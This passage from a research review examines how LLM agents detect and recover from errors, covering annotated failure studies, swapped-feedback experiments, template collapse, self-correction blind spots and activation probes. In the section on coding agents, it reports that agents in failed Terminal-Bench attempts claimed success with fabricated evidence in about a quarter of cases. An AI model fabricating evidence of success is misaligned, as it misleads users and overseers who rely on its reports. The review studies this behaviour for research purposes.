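Easy tasks probably lead to both more repairs and more successes. This alone could explain why attempts with a repair succeeded about three times as often, so the difference doesn't show that repairing errors helped. Suppose agents make one error in each of 100 easy attempts and 100 hard ones, and repairing it has no effect on the result. They repair 80 errors on the easy tasks and 20 on the hard ones, and they complete 70% of the easy attempts and 10% of the hard ones, with or without a repair. Of the 100 attempts with a repair, 56 easy ones and 2 hard ones succeed, or 58%. Of the 100 without a repair, 14 easy ones and 8 hard ones succeed, or 22%. These figures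 are very close to the real ones.

Some repairs must matter, since an agent can't book a flight from the wrong page, but others may not. About a fifth of the attempts with no repairs still succeeded, so either those errors didn't harm the final result or the annotators missed a repair. Partial recovery requires at least two errors, so this group excludes every attempt with a single error and probably contains more of the difficult tasks, which would explain its low figure.

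### Coding agents after a failure becomes fixed

In *Failure as a Process* (July 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues examined what agents do when recovery fails. They annotated 1,794 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, of which 1,184 failed. Each agent paired one of seven models, mostly from 2025, with one of three scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to the terminal.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed attempt and decided the final labels. Their agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.78 to 0.94 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But both people were checking a model's draft, so they may have agreed more often than they would have without it.

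The annotators marked three points in each failed attempt: the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure; lock-in, after which the agent made no successful repair; and the first visible sign that something was wrong. The attempts had a median length of 27 steps. The median positions were step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for lock-in and about step 16 for the first visible sign.

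In one case, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder in which Git tracks changes to files. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. By step 6 it had settled on building the site in the wrong folder, and it learned of the problem only at step 23, when its attempt to save the work in Git failed. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6. Lock-in here means only that the agent never recovered, since in principle it could still have moved the site after step 23.

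The table shows what agents mainly did after lock-in. Wasted steps are all the steps that failed attempts took after that point.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed attempts | Share of wasted steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
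| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Zhao and colleagues also labelled whether each agent recognised that it was failing, but report this only as part of these categories. Recognition is clearest in the 24% that knew something was wrong but kept fixing the wrong thing. These agents would score highly on a count of corrective language, since they spent a median of 21 steps on repairs. Agents that repeat an approach or run futile checks may not have noticed any problem.

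Agents fabricated evidence in 26% of failed attempts, and 84% of the fabrications began at or after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate because they can't recover. The timing fits that explanation, but the annotators chose the lock-in point after reading the rest of the attempt, and they could have decided that no repair was coming because they saw a fabricated result.

Mistakes were also common in successful attempts, 71% of which included a recovery from at least one error. Successful and failed attempts received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful attempts, compared with 37% of failed ones.

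This may be the study's best evidence that responding to errors matters, but the comparison favours successful attempts. In a failed attempt, a response counted only if it came before lock-in, and the median first visible sign came about four steps after the median lock-in. A successful attempt had no lock-in, so the agent had until the end to respond.

### Newer models in a game

Most of the agents in these two collections use models from 2025. Two other collections, from late 2026, cover newer models, though in quite different tasks.

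*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models on 150 tasks based on missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The agent sees screenshots and sends keyboard and mouse commands that last up to one second each. The researchers found and classified the first error in 565 of 900 attempts. They counted a recovery if, within the next ten decisions, the agent completed the task or made progress twice in a row.

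By this measure, agents recovered in 179 of the 565 cases, or 31.7%. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 65.7% of its cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 49.3%, while the other four models recovered in 21.6% to 25.6%.

The overall figure probably underestimates the agents' ability. Cases where the recording ended early or the evidence was unclear counted as failures to recover. Some tasks also left no room for repair. For example, a shooting task with a single target ends when the agent misses, and a vehicle-following task ends when the agent loses the vehicle.

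The differences between models are more informative because all six attempted the same tasks. These differences also appear within the two most common types of error. When the first error was a command in the wrong direction or of the wrong size, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 69.2% of cases and the four weaker models in 20.7% to 25.9%. When the first error was a failure to adjust to a changing situation, such as braking too late, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 67.6% of cases and the weaker models in 19.4% to 25.6%. After perception errors, such as confusing two map markers, GPT-6 Astra recovered in only 20.0% of cases, no better than some of the weaker models.

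Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 50 walking tasks. They rewarded the model mainly for reaching the destination, gave some credit for ending closer to it, and applied a small penalty for taking more than 100 turns. Success on separate walking tasks rose from 54.2% to 72.9%. The researchers report that the original model often repeated an ineffective action when something blocked its way, while the trained model used the feedback to change strategy.

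If that difference is typical, it would be a good example of correction emerging from a reward for progress, because the reward has no explicit term for correction. But first errors were not annotated before and after training, so there is no recovery rate to support the description. None of the annotated collections compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they show how often various agents recover but not whether reinforcement learning taught them to.

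### Detecting, correcting and adjusting

A single recovery rate doesn't show whether an agent catches a mistake early or only after it has caused a failure. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores these abilities separately for 12 models controlling simulated robot arms. Annotators judged whether the agent detected an error, corrected it while the action was still in progress, and adjusted its approach after a failure. The table shows how often they saw each behaviour, as a percentage of attempts with an observable error.

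| Model | Detected an error | Corrected it in progress | Adjusted after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 73.6 | 46.7 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.6 | 26.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.8 | 27.3 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 | 32.4 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8 | 1.9 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 9.8 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never corrected an error in progress but adjusted after failure more often than any other model. Qwen3.8-max was much better at correcting errors in progress. This difference would matter with a fragile object, because there may be no second attempt.

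Qwen3.8-max's lower score in the last column could partly reflect its success at early correction. An attempt with any observable error counted towards all three scores, so an agent that corrected a mistake early enough to avoid a failure may have had nothing to adjust to afterwards. The scores also describe whole attempts, not individual errors, and can't be compared directly with ReInBench's recovery rates.

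Three people labelled every attempt, and the majority decided. They were unanimous on 96% to 99% of the recovery labels. They also followed a useful rule that a model's actions, not just its written explanation, had to show the behaviour. A robot that wrote "the grip missed" and carried on regardless would get no credit. However, under this rule an agent that notices an error but can't think of a response looks the same as one that never noticed, so the detection score may partly measure the ability to respond.

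### Judges who know the ending

An annotator who knows that an attempt failed can search backwards for the cause, and may then judge an early choice too harshly. Zhao and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much hindsight contributes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the opening part of 600 attempts, without the outcome, and judge whether each had passed lock-in. When the model knew the task's main requirements, 82% of the attempts it flagged in their tests were locked in, but it caught at most 28.8% of the locked-in attempts. Many failures that were clear to annotators were therefore hard to identify at the time, although the model may also have missed some that a person would have caught.

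Choosing only failed attempts causes a different problem, because it leaves out attempts that succeeded after agents corrected an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed attempts by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of attempts, but no response removed the error.

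That last result is less damning than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the method. For each attempt, the annotator recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. This excluded any error that the agents had fully repaired, and many attempts with such repairs would have succeeded and so never entered the sample. The finding about unused evidence is more useful, though it would probably be less extreme if the sample included successful attempts.

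Even the starting point of an error depends on how annotators define it. Wang and colleagues compared Claude's starting points with existing human labels for 88 of these attempts. The human labels marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and Claude placed the start earlier in 37 cases. Using one starting point instead of the other would change any measure of how long an agent took to recover.

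*VABench* checked whether its annotators had simply inferred the labels from success or failure. For two of the nine behaviours scored, the labels matched the result in only about 31% of attempts, so the annotators weren't copying it. But neither score measured recovery, and the annotators could see how each task ended. Hiding the ending until they had labelled the error and its repair would be a better safeguard.

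### Time limits and easier errors

An agent can recover only while the attempt is still running. Suppose it has a 20% chance of repairing an error on each step. It will then repair the error about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) with three steps left, and about 89% of the time with ten. An agent whose errors come late will therefore appear worse at recovery than an equally able one whose errors come early. ReInBench counts any repair before the end of the recording, while GTAGym stops after ten decisions, so their recovery rates would differ even for the same agent on the same tasks.

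Time limits also affect comparisons of speed. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and they suggest limiting how long agents try. But a successful recovery ends when the error is fixed, while a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or the attempt ends. The difference therefore doesn't show that the steps saved by stopping a repair at step 6 would outweigh the successful recoveries lost.

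Some errors are also easier to recover from than others. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor that saw the task and up to five steps ending at the error, but nothing the agent did afterwards. For 74% to 77% of desktop errors, depending on the agent, it correctly predicted whether the agent would recover. Always guessing each agent's more common outcome would be right for 54% to 66% of the desktop errors in the full collection. Much of what determines recovery is therefore visible before the agent responds to the error. A model may have a high recovery rate partly because it makes easier errors, and annotated records, unlike replay tests, can't rule this out.

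### Reasoning that may not explain the action

Annotators often rely on an agent's written reasoning to decide whether it recognised an error, but that text may not reflect why the agent acted. An agent could write that it had clicked the wrong field and then go back a page, even though it would have gone back after any unexpected screen. In the RAGEN experiments, some agents succeeded even though their reasoning described things that weren't there. An agent may also respond to an error without mentioning it, and some of the 172 ReInBench recoveries with no visible recognition may be cases of this.

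The records can also contain text that no agent wrote. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers multi-agent systems, and in 26 of 58 failed attempts by one of them, a content filter stopped the agent in charge and the surrounding software produced the final answer. An annotator who attributed that answer to the agent would look for a reasoning mistake that the agent never made.

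## Tests of whether a recovery responds to the error or follows a script

An agent's written explanation is weak evidence of why it made a repair. Researchers can get better evidence by changing what the agent is told about the error and keeping everything else the same. If the agent recovers just as often when that information is missing or wrong, it probably wasn't using the information.

### Four explanations of a successful retry

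Suppose a model writes a program for a robot arm, and the arm drops a cube. The model receives a report of the failure and writes a second program, which works. The second program could have worked for at least four reasons.

The second program may have succeeded only because the model had another try. The model chooses its words partly at random, so a second program can succeed even if the model ignores the report. Or the report may have included general advice, such as where to grip the cube, which would have helped the first time too. The model may also follow a fixed routine after any failure, such as starting again with simpler code. Finally, it may have used the report to work out what went wrong and changed that.

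| Explanation | If the report is removed | If the report describes another failure | If the model gets the report before its first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another random try | No change | No change | No change |
| General advice | Recovery falls | No change, if it concerns the same task | First attempts improve |
| Fixed routine | No change, if the model still knows it failed | No change | Little benefit |
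| Use of the particular failure | Recovery falls | Recovery falls | Little benefit |

Swapping the error report for one about a different failure can show whether an agent uses the details of its particular failure or only the general advice in the report. Removing the report can't show this, because recovery should fall in either case. Neither change distinguishes a fixed routine from another random try, but a useful routine should succeed more often than the same number of fresh attempts. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same agent.

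Resampling, the oldest of these controls, means generating fresh attempts without feedback. Olausson and colleagues (2024) compared it with self-repair on programming problems. According to Aphale and Singh, self-repair often did no better than resampling with the same amount of computing.

Gehring and colleagues (2025) have also tried swapping the feedback. They developed RLEF, which uses reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from running the code they write, and tested random feedback taken from unrelated programming problems. This test can show whether feedback needs to concern the right problem, but researchers have to swap feedback between failures on the same task to find out whether it needs to concern the right error.

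### Swapped feedback for a robot arm

Aphale and Singh did this in November 2026 with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model that writes programs. Its task was to write programs that made a simulated robot arm lift a cube or stack one cube on another. The prompt named the objects and listed the available commands, including one for looking up an object's position. Of the model's 360 first programs, 18.9% succeeded. The researchers set aside 40 of the failures for development and used the other 252 for the tests.

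After each failure, a set of rules assigned it one of 14 labels, such as "released after lift". Each label had a fixed message with a short diagnosis and instructions, for example to keep the gripper closed after lifting. The simulator then returned the objects to their starting positions, and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one. It had up to five retries, and messages from earlier failures stayed in its prompt.

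In one control, the researchers took each message from a different failure on the same task. In another, they used the same message after every failure on a task, choosing it based on the development failures. The table shows the share of the 252 failures that ended in success within five retries.

| What the model received | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 68.3% |
| Message matched to the failure | 85.3% |
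| Message for a different failure | 86.1% |
| One fixed message per task | 86.1% |
| Programming rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |
| Matched message and the failed program, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

Much of the recovery came from having more tries. If each retry had the same 18.9% chance of success as a first attempt, at least one of five retries would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.811⁵), close to the 68.3% for resampling. The messages added about 17 percentage points, but matching them to the failure added no detectable benefit (95% confidence interval −6.3 to +4.8 points), though a small one is still possible.

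With the swapped messages, the model may still have received the right advice for an earlier error by the later retries. For example, if it first failed to grasp the cube and then dropped it, the swapped message for the second failure could be about grasping. The fixed message doesn't have this problem, and it worked just as well.

The advice worked even better when given before any failure. On 700 new scenes, the fixed message raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, the model had succeeded in 92.4% of scenes, compared with 89.6% when it received matched messages after each failure. This difference could be due to chance, but the early advice also used about a fifth less text per solved scene. Six independent attempts, each with a 36.9% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 94% of the time, so general advice and repeated tries can account for nearly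 all of the result.

The early prompt was an exact copy of the retry prompt, including the statement that attempt 0 had failed, even though no such failure had happened. It also had longer instructions for writing the program, which could explain part of the improvement.

The study shows how easily researchers can mistake the effect of good advice for self-correction. It leaves open whether models can use information about their errors, because this model received very little of it. A label might indicate that the grasp failed, but not that the gripper had closed two centimetres to the left of the cube. The model also saw its old program only when asked to edit it. Editing worked poorly, perhaps because the model made only small changes or because the request to edit also changed the instructions.

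The model also didn't have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, because the cube was always back in its original place. The test involved no reinforcement learning. Running it on a model before and after such training would be more informative. If training taught the model to use information about its failures, swapping that information should hurt its performance more after training than before.

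Testing whether feedback helps larger models would require harder tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recovered from the same 52 of 55 stacking failures whether it received matched messages or was resampled, which left almost no room for feedback to improve recovery.

### Repeating the same kind of failure

Researchers can also leave the feedback unchanged and check whether a model uses the error. If the model learns from a failure, its next attempt should be less likely to fail in the same way.

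*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested whether recoveries respond to the error in eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to produce new trick questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the obvious answer is wrong, and could not reuse questions from published versions of the test. When a question failed, the model explained why, wrote itself some advice and tried again. The models worked only with text and had no environment to act in, so this was not an agent task.

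When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time (484 of 567). Some kinds of failure were much more common than others, so two unrelated failures would often match. Shuffling the failures gave a match rate of 74.7%, so the models repeated the same kind of failure about 11 percentage points more often than chance.

In one case, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a pond. It wrongly reasoned that the riddle wasn't part of the test, and after reflecting it proposed the same riddle for the same reason. The model could state the rule against copying but didn't apply it correctly.

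Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the models improved mainly by chance, but their results support this for only one of the two versions of the task. When models had to invent questions, 17.2% passed at first and 28.1% passed in the end. If each failed question had the same chance on a second try, 31% would have passed. When models could find and use existing trick questions, 28.9% passed at first and 60.2% passed in the end, more than the 49% expected from chance alone. This calculation is rough because some models and sessions were better than others, but something besides an extra try seems to have helped in the second version.

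The researchers also had the models retry without written advice, which worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice they tested. The third kind, a full explanation of the failure, did better by roughly one question per session.

The 85.4% figure also excludes all second attempts that passed, including any in which the model fixed the fault it had identified. It is good evidence that many failed revisions didn't address the problem, but it doesn't show how often revisions overall did. In an agent's records, a fairer measure would be how often the same error recurs across all retries, compared with fresh attempts at the same tasks.

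### Reasoning that varies but ignores the situation

A fixed routine can be hard to spot if the agent describes it differently each time. For example, an agent might write "I should get closer to the target" on one turn and "the goal is some distance away, so I'll approach it" on another, regardless of what it sees.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. Their paper, from April 2026, follows up the earlier RAGEN experiments, in which agents' reasoning shrank to a few fixed phrases. A common way to watch for such problems is to track entropy, which measures how varied a model's output is. But entropy can stay high after the reasoning has stopped responding to the situation, because it can be split into two parts:

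H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is all the input the model has received before it starts reasoning, and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) is the total variety in the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input is fixed. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero.

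Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it by trying to match each piece of reasoning to the input that produced it. They take P inputs, with several pieces of reasoning for each, and calculate the probability the model assigns to each piece after each of the P inputs. They count a match if the true input makes the piece most probable. With 64 inputs, reasoning that ignores the input would match 1 time in 64, or about 1.6%. Their training batches usually had eight inputs, so the chance rate was usually 12.5%.

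A second version also measures how clear the match is. For each piece of reasoning, it calculates

[log p(Z | X_true) − log((1/P) Σ p(Z | X_j))] / |Z|

where the sum runs over all P inputs and |Z| is the length of the reasoning in tokens. Suppose there are two inputs and a piece of reasoning has a log-probability of −20 after the true one. If it is also −20 after the other, the top line is zero and the reasoning reveals nothing about its input. If it is −26 after the other, the top line is about 0.69. That is almost the maximum for two inputs, log 2, so scores from batches of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

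Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on several agent and reasoning tasks. When they applied no remedy, the match rate fell early in training while entropy stayed high, and task success fell later. Across training runs, their best mutual-information measure correlated with success at +0.39, while entropy measures correlated at −0.11 to −0.14.

They attribute the collapse to tasks where every attempt earns about the same reward, which teaches the model little. Other parts of the training objective then dominate the update, limiting how far the model changes or encouraging variety regardless of what the input requires. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the model succeeded in 21.1% of attempts when they trained it only on the quarter of tasks with the most varied rewards. Training on the quarter with the least varied rewards gave 11.0% and a lower mutual-information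 score.

Mutual information isn't a complete measure of good reasoning, though. In another Sokoban experiment, keeping only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent could also score well by copying the position of every box into its reasoning and then giving the same stock advice every time.

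### Using the match test on corrections

The same test could show whether an agent's corrections depend on its errors:

1. Collect 64 error states from similar tasks, with a range of causes.
2. Have the agent respond several times to each one.
3. Calculate how probable each response would be after each of the 64 histories.
4. Count how often the true history makes the response most probable, and compare the result with 1 in 64.

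A score near chance would be strong evidence that the recovery follows a script. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a response could be matched to its history by a file name that has nothing to do with the error. A better test would use pairs of histories for the same task that differ only in what went wrong, which would make chance one in two.

The agent's actions need to be scored separately from its text, because an agent might quote the exact error message and then do what it does after every failure. Researchers would also need to check whether the response fixed the error, since an agent can react differently to each error and still fix none of them. Running the test on the model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training made its corrections more specific to the error.

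### The same error from a different source

A model may also respond to something other than the content of an error, such as who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models that don't produce long reasoning before they answer. It put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, a model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 was 3, but when the same words appeared as its own answer, it stopped without correcting them.

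Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. Since the models could often correct the error when it came from a user, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap.

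The two conditions also differ in where the model starts. When replying to a user, it begins a new message, but when continuing its own answer, it is already partway through a message and can end it there. The design can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the source.

The result is also much weaker for errors the models really made. Tsui collected mistakes that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they didn't know how to correct the rest. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many real errors a model would fix if it treated them as someone else's.

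Adding "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. This shows that the models could often correct the error and needed only a prompt to do so. But "Wait" contains no information about the error, so a model could respond by rechecking whatever came before. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted a small model to reconsider, it changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. Adding "Wait" after correct statements would show whether the models in this test were more selective.

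Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this partly to training on text that contains errors and corrections, and suggests that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards supplies such text. The tests don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because some of the models with small blind spots learned by imitation. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. In the test based on grade-school mathematics, it did slightly better after its own errors (91.6%) than after a user's (88.9%).

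### Naming an error and fixing it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed part of the difference between the two conditions. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it. Then they told the model to check its reasoning. In some versions they also repeated the false statement verbatim in a user message, a tool response or a block of stored memory.

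The table shows how often the model explicitly flagged the statement as wrong, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, which is also the model in the first row. Each row covers about 30 tasks.

| Model and task | In its own reasoning only | Repeated by the user | Repeated by a tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
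| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

At least one new source made a statistically significant difference in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Of the models in the table, gpt-oss-20B, which was trained to reason, had the least room to improve. In a smaller check, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the error every time, wherever it appeared.

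Repeating a statement also draws attention to it, which could explain the effect. The researchers tested this by repeating the statement within Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only 6.7 points. Setting the statement apart with a neutral marker raised the rate from 16.7% to 40.0%, and labelling it as memory raised the rate to 70.0%. So a little under half of the 53.3-point increase came from making the statement stand out, and the rest came from its apparent source.

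These percentages measure how often the models named the error. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false statement, and changing its source made no statistically significant difference to final answers, though the study had so few tasks that it could have missed a moderate effect. Counting only explicit corrections would still make these models seem much worse at self-correction than their answers suggest.

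In a separate experiment, the source of a false statement did affect whether the model adopted it. Chen and colleagues added a false statement to mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly. The model adopted the statement in 83.3% of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from outside. Telling the model to treat the memory as true without checking raised the rate for outside statements to 70%.

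This could matter for agents, because feedback from the environment usually arrives as a tool response, while the agent's mistaken plan stays in its own reasoning. An agent may be good at noticing errors in the feedback but poor at noticing them in its plan. Outside sources don't always have this advantage, though, since Llama-3.3-70B almost never flagged a false statement from a tool in mathematics. Researchers who test agents on someone else's failed attempt should therefore report how they present it, since the format alone could change the result.

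### Whether reinforcement learning makes reflection genuine

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu et al., March 2026) claims that its form of reinforcement learning produces "genuine self-reflection", whereas fine-tuning on written reflections produces only an imitation.

Their method starts with expert demonstrations. At each step, the model being trained suggests its own action, and the researchers pair it with the expert's action. The model sees both in random order, reasons about them and picks one. It is trained with GRPO and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action. It never sees an example of the reasoning, so it has to find reasoning that leads to the right choice. After this stage, the model trains on the task itself in the usual way.

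The comparison method, Early Experience, tries both actions, has the model explain in writing why the expert's was better, and trains the model to reproduce that explanation. With Qwen3-8B on household tasks in ALFWorld, Early Experience reached 87.9%, and the new training followed by ordinary imitation reached 91.4%. Across the tests, the new method's average advantage was 2.4 points.

This modest gain in task success doesn't show whether the reflection is genuine. Where a behaviour came from and whether it depends on the error are separate questions, but the claim combines them. A model can learn a rigid routine from rewards, as template collapse shows, and it can learn from examples to correct errors it has never seen, as the imitation-trained model did in the blind-spot tests. The new training also doesn't show the model its own failed attempts, so it could teach the model to recognise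 actions an expert would take, which is useful, without teaching it to diagnose a mistake.

In a revised version of the paper, the researchers tested the role of the reasoning more directly by giving the trained model 400 new pairs of actions from ALFWorld.

| Condition | Original Qwen3-8B, right choice | Trained model, right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its own reasoning | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| Chooses without reasoning | 46.3% | 80.8% |
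| Continues from inserted reasoning for the wrong action | 2.3% | 50.8% |

The trained model did almost as well without writing any reasoning, so most of what it learned doesn't depend on written reflection. It was much better than the original model at resisting a bad argument in its own reasoning. It may have detected the flaw in the argument, or training may have made the expert's action so likely that the argument didn't change its choice.

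The revised paper also tests a version that replaces the reinforcement learning in the first stage with fine-tuning on the correct choice, without any reasoning. After the same later training, this version scored 94.8% in familiar ALFWorld rooms and 92.8% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 96.2% and 91.5% for the full method. The full method had a larger advantage in online shopping (42.8% compared with 37.7%). Rewarding the reasoning therefore seems to help on some tasks, but much of the benefit can come from learning which action is right.

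The most relevant evidence is a single example. An agent had cleaned a spoon at the sink and tried to put it on the dining table, but the environment repeatedly returned "Nothing happens." The agent worked out that it was still at the sink and walked to the table. A model trained only by imitation repeated a failed action more than 30 times in a similar situation.

The first agent's reasoning fits the error well, but the agent could also be following a routine, because "go to the place named in the task" would be the right repair for many failures in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues could test this by changing the reason for the failure. If the agent were already at the table but had left the spoon behind, the environment would give the same unhelpful reply. An agent responding to the error would then fetch the spoon, while one following the routine would try to go to the table again.

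### When a routine is good enough

A scripted recovery can still be useful, since a robot can succeed in stacking a cube without diagnosing its earlier mistake. In the robot study, the fixed message worked as well as feedback matched to the failure, and no one had to identify the failure before using it.

Some developers deliberately train agents to follow routines. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) finds reusable reflection skills by comparing successful and failed attempts, then trains agents to apply them. It reports better use of tools over long tasks and more resistance to faulty tool responses and noisy user input. Reusable skills are supposed to work for many errors, so swapping one error for another of the same kind shouldn't make them fail. Choosing the right skill for an error is a limited form of responding to it.

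A scripted recovery fails when the usual repair is wrong. Aphale and Singh found an example in a task that required picking up a nut by its rim. Their feedback message after a failed grasp was to aim for the centre of the object, which had helped with cubes. The model recovered from 82.5% of failures with this advice and from 97.5% when it tried again without feedback.

A routine can also do harm when an action has lasting effects. Retrying is harmless if the simulator resets the scene, but it can place a duplicate order if the first attempt went through and only the confirmation page failed to load.

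An ordinary benchmark may not reveal either problem. Suppose 80% of the errors in a test have the same cause, and the agent's routine repairs all of those and no others. Its recovery rate will be 80%. If only 20% of the errors it meets later have that cause, the rate will fall to 20%, although the agent hasn't changed. Reporting the recovery rate separately for each cause would show that the agent recovers only from errors with that one cause.

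An outcome reward is also the same whether the model diagnoses the error or follows a routine that works. If one repair fixes most of the errors a model makes in training, the reward does little to encourage more specific responses. Training tasks in which similar-looking failures need different repairs would do more to encourage diagnosis.

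## Evidence from inside the model

Swapping an error message can show whether a recovery depends on that message, but not whether the model already had information about its error or used that information. To find out, researchers examine activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token.

### How a probe reads an error signal

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as "this answer is wrong", from activations. Training one takes four steps:

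1. Run the model on many problems and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer.
3. Give each activation a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.
4. Test the probe on problems it wasn't trained on.

In symbols, the probe calculates

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change.

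The usual metric for a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen non-error. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. If the probe gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two right answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

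A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting task difficulty rather than errors, since harder problems produce more errors. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing an agent's attempts at the same task. The model's output may also contain much of the information the probe finds in the activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.06.

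The larger problem is that a probe is a separate program from the model. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but the model's later calculations may not use it.

To test whether a model uses information found in its activations, researchers need to change the activations and see how the model's behavior changes. They can copy activations from one run into another (patching), replace them with an average that removes the details of the case (ablation), or add a chosen direction to them (steering). Steering changes the activations h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α is its strength. Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so a good test also includes equally large changes in random directions.

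### A signal that helps a model flag its errors

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used probes and interventions in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions briefly, without written reasoning, and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

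Probes trained on the model's activations at the line break right after its answer predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. At that point, the model had not yet processed the request to check the answer. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence and output probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.715.

Predicting whether a correction would succeed was much harder. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Across these 856 changes, the probe ranked a successful correction above a failed one only 61% of the time (AUROC 0.614). Stated confidence and output probabilities did no better than chance (AUROC 0.475). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC reached 0.774.

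The probe predicted successful corrections much better when Gemma judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.813 to 0.858. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma changed more of these answers, and a more varied set of them. It may also be because Gemma could answer many of these questions correctly itself, so the probe could do well by separating familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC of 0.614 is more relevant to self-correction because it concerns Gemma's own errors.

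The researchers then tested whether the model used the signal. They used d′ to measure how well it told right answers from wrong ones; d′ is zero when a model accepts both equally often. Replacing the answer's input with an average of other answers lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single middle layer, raised it back to 0.89. A probe could also read the signal at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect. This is direct evidence that a model may not use information that a probe can read.

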